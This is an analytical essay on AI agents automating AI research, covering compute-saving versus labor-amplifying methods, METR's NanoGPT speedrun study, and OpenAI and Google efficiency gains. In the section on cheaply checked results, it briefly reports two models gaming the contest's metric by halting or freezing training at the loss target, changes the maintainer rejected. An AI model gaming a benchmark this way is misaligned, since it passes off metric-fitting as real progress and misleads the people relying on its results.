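One of these problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine with idle processors but no free memory, or the reverse, can't take another job. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs that leaves fewer machines in this state. Google DeepMind reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The gain applies to every kind of job, so the formula helps both experiments and AI researchers.

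AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that controls how a chip carries out one operation, in this case multiplying matrices. The company reports that the kernel became 23 percent faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. The method is compute-saving, but the two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

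### Faster training code

Anthropic tests its Claude models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. This is compute-saving work, but the speedup does not carry over to the code that trains Claude.

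The METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite used a problem on which people had already made most of the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In March 2026 they set a record of 85.56 seconds, down from 45 minutes. METR (2026) started agents from that record and ran six models with budgets of up to $10,000 each, which paid for both the model and its experiments.

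Chance makes some training runs faster than others, so METR later reran the agents' solutions many times. It found no speedup from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent.

For a human comparison, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants. Six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8 percent, had taken them about 140 hours. Their answers and an AI model's estimates for other entries suggest that each 1 percent of speed took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, this gives the figure of roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent.

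METR then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of what people need to spend for a given gain. If a 1 percent gain costs them $1,000, the horizons shrink to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it costs them $10,000, the horizons grow to $14,400 and $9,400.

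Some of the gains would also be of little use outside the contest. Its maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training text but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The difference between a 52-fold speedup and one of 1.5 percent probably comes mostly from the starting point. Anthropic's program leaves a lot of room for improvement, while contestants had already beaten the speedrun record 77 times. A laboratory's own training code is more like the speedrun, because skilled engineers have been improving it for years.

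METR's result may already be out of date, because the test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists a NanoGPT score of 9.69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.65 percent for GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to compare with METR's because OpenAI does not give the starting record or the budget. GPT-5.6 Terra, which is cheaper than Sol, scored 14.5 percent, which suggests that the scores are noisy.

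AI systems have also set records in the contest itself. In an April note on the contest's history, METR (2026) lists four records that the organizers credit jointly to an agent and a person. The agents saved compute by improving kernels, the division of work between chips, and the training schedule. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR considers none of the four a deep idea, but finds them similar to other recent entries. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the records or how closely people directed the agents.

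### Cheaper inference and teams of agents

The largest gains a laboratory has reported from its own production systems are in inference. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run the company's models for users. This rewrite and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving the models by 20 percent.

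Sol also improved speculative decoding. In this technique, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than producing them one by one. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model, then supervised the training of the new one. OpenAI reports that this increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

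Both improvements are mainly labor-amplifying in a laboratory where AI systems do research, because the same chips can now run more agents. They also save compute in experiments that generate a lot of text, such as reinforcement learning. The work on the draft model shows that labor-amplifying research can need many experiments too. No outsider has checked either figure.

Better coordination of agents is a purer case of labor amplification, but there is less evidence of how much it helps research. GPT-5.6 has a setting called ultra, in which four agents work on a task in parallel. Ultra raised Sol's score from 88.8 to 91.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 90.4 to 92.2 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. OpenAI says ultra uses more tokens to get better and faster results. It therefore gets more work done per hour but possibly less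 per chip-hour, and a laboratory short of chips would care more about work per chip-hour. Neither test measures research, and OpenAI does not say that AI systems designed the setting.

METR noticed a similar effect when it improved its own research tools to let agents run several experiments at once instead of waiting for each to finish. The agents used up their inference budgets about twice as fast. METR also had an informal impression that the agents became slightly more ambitious.

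| Work | Reported gain | Who measured it | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centers | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google DeepMind | Both |
| Kernel for training Gemini | 1% less training time | Google DeepMind | Compute-saving |
| Anthropic's training-code test | about 52 times faster | Anthropic | Compute-saving |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1 to 1.5% faster | METR | Compute-saving |
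| Kernels for running OpenAI's models | 20% lower serving costs | OpenAI | Mainly labor-amplifying |
| Draft model for speculative decoding | over 15% more efficient generation | OpenAI | Mainly labor-amplifying |
| Four agents working in parallel | 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | OpenAI | Labor-amplifying per hour, perhaps not per chip-hour |

Counting the rows would not show the direction of research, because companies choose which successes to publish and some successes are easier to express as a number. For example, a faster kernel is easier to score than a tool that helps a hundred agents avoid duplicating each other's work.

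### Work that improves neither input

AI systems spend much of their time on research tasks that do not produce a new method of either kind. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they also used the agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. OpenAI reports that attendance fell at the office hours some teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them.

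This work adds to research labor (L in the production function) without raising either multiplier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes another example. Post-training turns a model trained on text into a useful assistant, and people would otherwise have done it. A laboratory could therefore have many AI researchers at work while people still choose between compute-saving and labor-amplifying methods.

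### How laboratories divide their compute

When AI systems supply the research labor, the split of chips between running AI researchers and running experiments shows how much each contributes at the margin. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but the other 90 percent covers all training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product, so the estimate does not show this split. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Jacob Morrison and colleagues that found similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models, but they found no data from any laboratory on the share that goes to running AI researchers.

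OpenAI has since published a growth rate for a similar measure. In its GPT-5.6 announcement of July 9, 2026, the company said the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, the number of tokens its agents used internally rose about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

The two growth rates may differ because the token count also covers departments outside research, where use grew more slowly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use of Codex rose 56-fold in research between November 2025 and June 2026, but 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal work. Newer models may also need more compute per token.

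A σ above one could produce such a shift. In the shared-chip model with a σ of 2, the ratio of inference compute to experimental compute rises 100-fold only if AI researchers become 100 times as productive per chip-hour relative to experiments. With a σ of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's estimate using raw compute, they would still have to become about 18 times as productive within six months. A high σ may have contributed to the increase but is unlikely to explain all of it.

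A better explanation for much of it is that AI systems became able to do more kinds of work. Suppose they go from doing 1 percent of research tasks to 20 percent, and each task takes the same amount of inference compute. Their compute then rises 20-fold whatever the value of σ. The spread of their work from writing code to technical help and monitoring fits this explanation.

The starting share was also very small. It must have been below 1 percent, since a hundredfold increase from 1 percent would take up all the research compute. The same increase would bring a starting share of 0.01 percent to only 1 percent, and one of 0.1 percent to 10 percent. When use begins near zero, a few months of ordinary adoption can multiply it a hundredfold. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents stays near zero through February,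 then reaches about $50 by April and $150 by June.

The median researcher's spending rose again after the July announcement, to over $600 a day by mid-August. For comparison, an eight-hour day costs $1,200 at METR's wage of $150 an hour. The heaviest tenth of users were each spending more than $7,000 a day, nearly six times that daily wage. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so they probably overstate its own costs. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led researchers to use more AI labor, which could again mean either a high σ or a wider range of tasks.

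An outsider would need the actual shares and a measure of which tasks the agents were doing to tell these explanations apart. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring laboratories to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labor.

### What the speedrun budgets show

METR's study is a rare look at such a division on a single project. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. The two contestants METR interviewed had set about 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of their records. If those records took as long on average as the six they described, chips were roughly 7 percent of the combined cost of chips and labor.

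When the labor became cheaper, the experiments' share of the cost rose about tenfold, as the theory predicts for complements. But METR gave its agents continuous access to 32 H100s, and it believes they ran many wasteful experiments as a result. The human contestants mostly tried ideas on a single chip and rented eight only for the final tests. The experiments' larger share with agents therefore partly reflects how METR set up the study.

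METR expects cheaper experiments to lower the agents' costs without much increasing the speedup they eventually reach, even though a cost share of 70 to 90 percent would suggest that compute-saving methods are the more valuable kind for such a project. One human contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents seem to have had the same problem, with fewer good ideas than the humans. More capable models would have helped them more than cheaper chip time or more agents.

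### Results that are cheap to check

A computer can quickly score nearly all the work in the table. When each test is quick and reliable, an agent can try hundreds of changes, so laboratories get more from automated researchers on such problems.

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, one NanoGPT run costs less than 60 cents, and the eight runs that METR told agents to use to confirm a result together cost less than $5. By contrast, METR notes that a new pretraining method may not show its true value in a frontier model until the laboratory has spent millions of dollars on training.

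Ease of testing does not consistently favor either compute-saving or labor-amplifying methods. Kernels for training save compute, kernels for inference amplify AI labor, and an agent can test either in minutes. New architectures, which save compute, are harder to test. So are better ways of coordinating agents, which amplify AI labor and may require a whole research project for each test. The table may include so many kernels because they are easy to score, whatever the value of σ.

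A laboratory can change which work is easy to check. OpenAI invested in tools that verify kernels, including one called FpSan, and trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in two programming languages it maintains. These investments could be a response to market size, since a company that runs its models for a billion users gains a lot from each faster kernel.

Quick tests can also reward the wrong thing. Opus 4.8 gained about half a percent in the speedrun by stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 gained about as much by freezing part of the network when the loss came close to the target. The maintainer rejected both changes as too closely fitted to the contest.

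### Methods that soon reach a limit

Some of the work that is easiest to automate has little room for improvement, such as a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed. Even without such a limit, improving one part of a system helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which a model needs two processes and their compute costs add up:

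1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2,

where A is overall efficiency and A_1 and A_2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI can improve only the second process, which takes 20 percent of the compute. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.22 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can raise this figure above 1.25. They call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

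A line of research with a low ceiling can contribute less in total, but it may still be the best place to start. If kernel work takes few resources and produces a 20 percent saving within weeks, a laboratory should do it even when the value of σ implies a different priority. The first projects a laboratory gives AI researchers are therefore a poor guide to what those researchers will work on later. Training algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and have no comparable ceiling in sight, but they are harder to test.

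### The bill for serving customers

OpenAI's stated reason for the work on inference is that "model demand is growing faster than capacity." It says its main aim is to serve more tokens with the same hardware. This is a market-size effect, but the market is the company's customers rather than its AI researchers.

Suppose a company uses 50 percent of its chips to serve customers, 45 percent for experiments and 5 percent to run AI researchers. For research alone, a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of experiments is nine times as valuable as the same gain in inference, because experiments use nine times as many chips as the AI researchers. But inference also serves customers. Across the whole company, the inference gain frees 0.55 percent of all chips, compared with 0.45 percent for the experiment gain, so the company would choose to improve inference.

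Inference savings can also free chips for research. If the company cut its serving costs by 20 percent and the number of requests stayed the same, it would free 10 percent of its chips. Moving them to experiments would increase experimental compute by 22 percent. A method that looks labor-amplifying would then mainly relieve the shortage of experimental compute. But when customer demand exceeds capacity, the company has good reason to use the freed chips to serve more customers.

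Customer demand could therefore instead explain both inference improvements in the table. An outsider could separate the effect of customer demand from that of research needs by looking at methods that never benefit customers, such as better ways to choose experiments or tools that only research agents use. Laboratories have published very little about these methods.

### Running out of easy improvements

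Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach, and people have to pick the rest. Once the robot has finished, a second robot of the same height helps very little, while a second person can still pick high apples.

In this model, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as METR found in the speedrun. Their performance depends on how much agents, but not people, have already worked on the problem. *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on the same model, estimates from a loose reading of the evidence that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional work.

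METR's figure for Opus 4.8 is much lower, since $3,300 pays for only about 22 hours at $150 an hour. Under the model, one possible reason is that other agents had already contributed to the speedrun before METR's starting point. The estimate of a month may also be too high for a problem where many of the remaining improvements are small.

If the model is right, ten times as many agents provide less than ten times as much research labor, because they all pursue the same improvements. The tenfold case would then overstate how much research labor the laboratories have gained so far. The growth in agent use at OpenAI would have raised research labor by much less than the token counts suggest, so the price effect and the market-size effect would both have been correspondingly weaker.

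In the model, laboratories also have a reason to spread their agents across both kinds of method. Suppose σ is well below one, so that compute-saving methods are the more valuable kind. Once a laboratory's agents have found the compute-saving improvements they are able to find, the laboratory gains more by moving them to labor-amplifying work. A new generation of AI models can find more of them, so the laboratory would assign it to compute-saving problems first. Automated research would then alternate between the two kinds of method after each model release, even if the relative value of compute and labor never changed.
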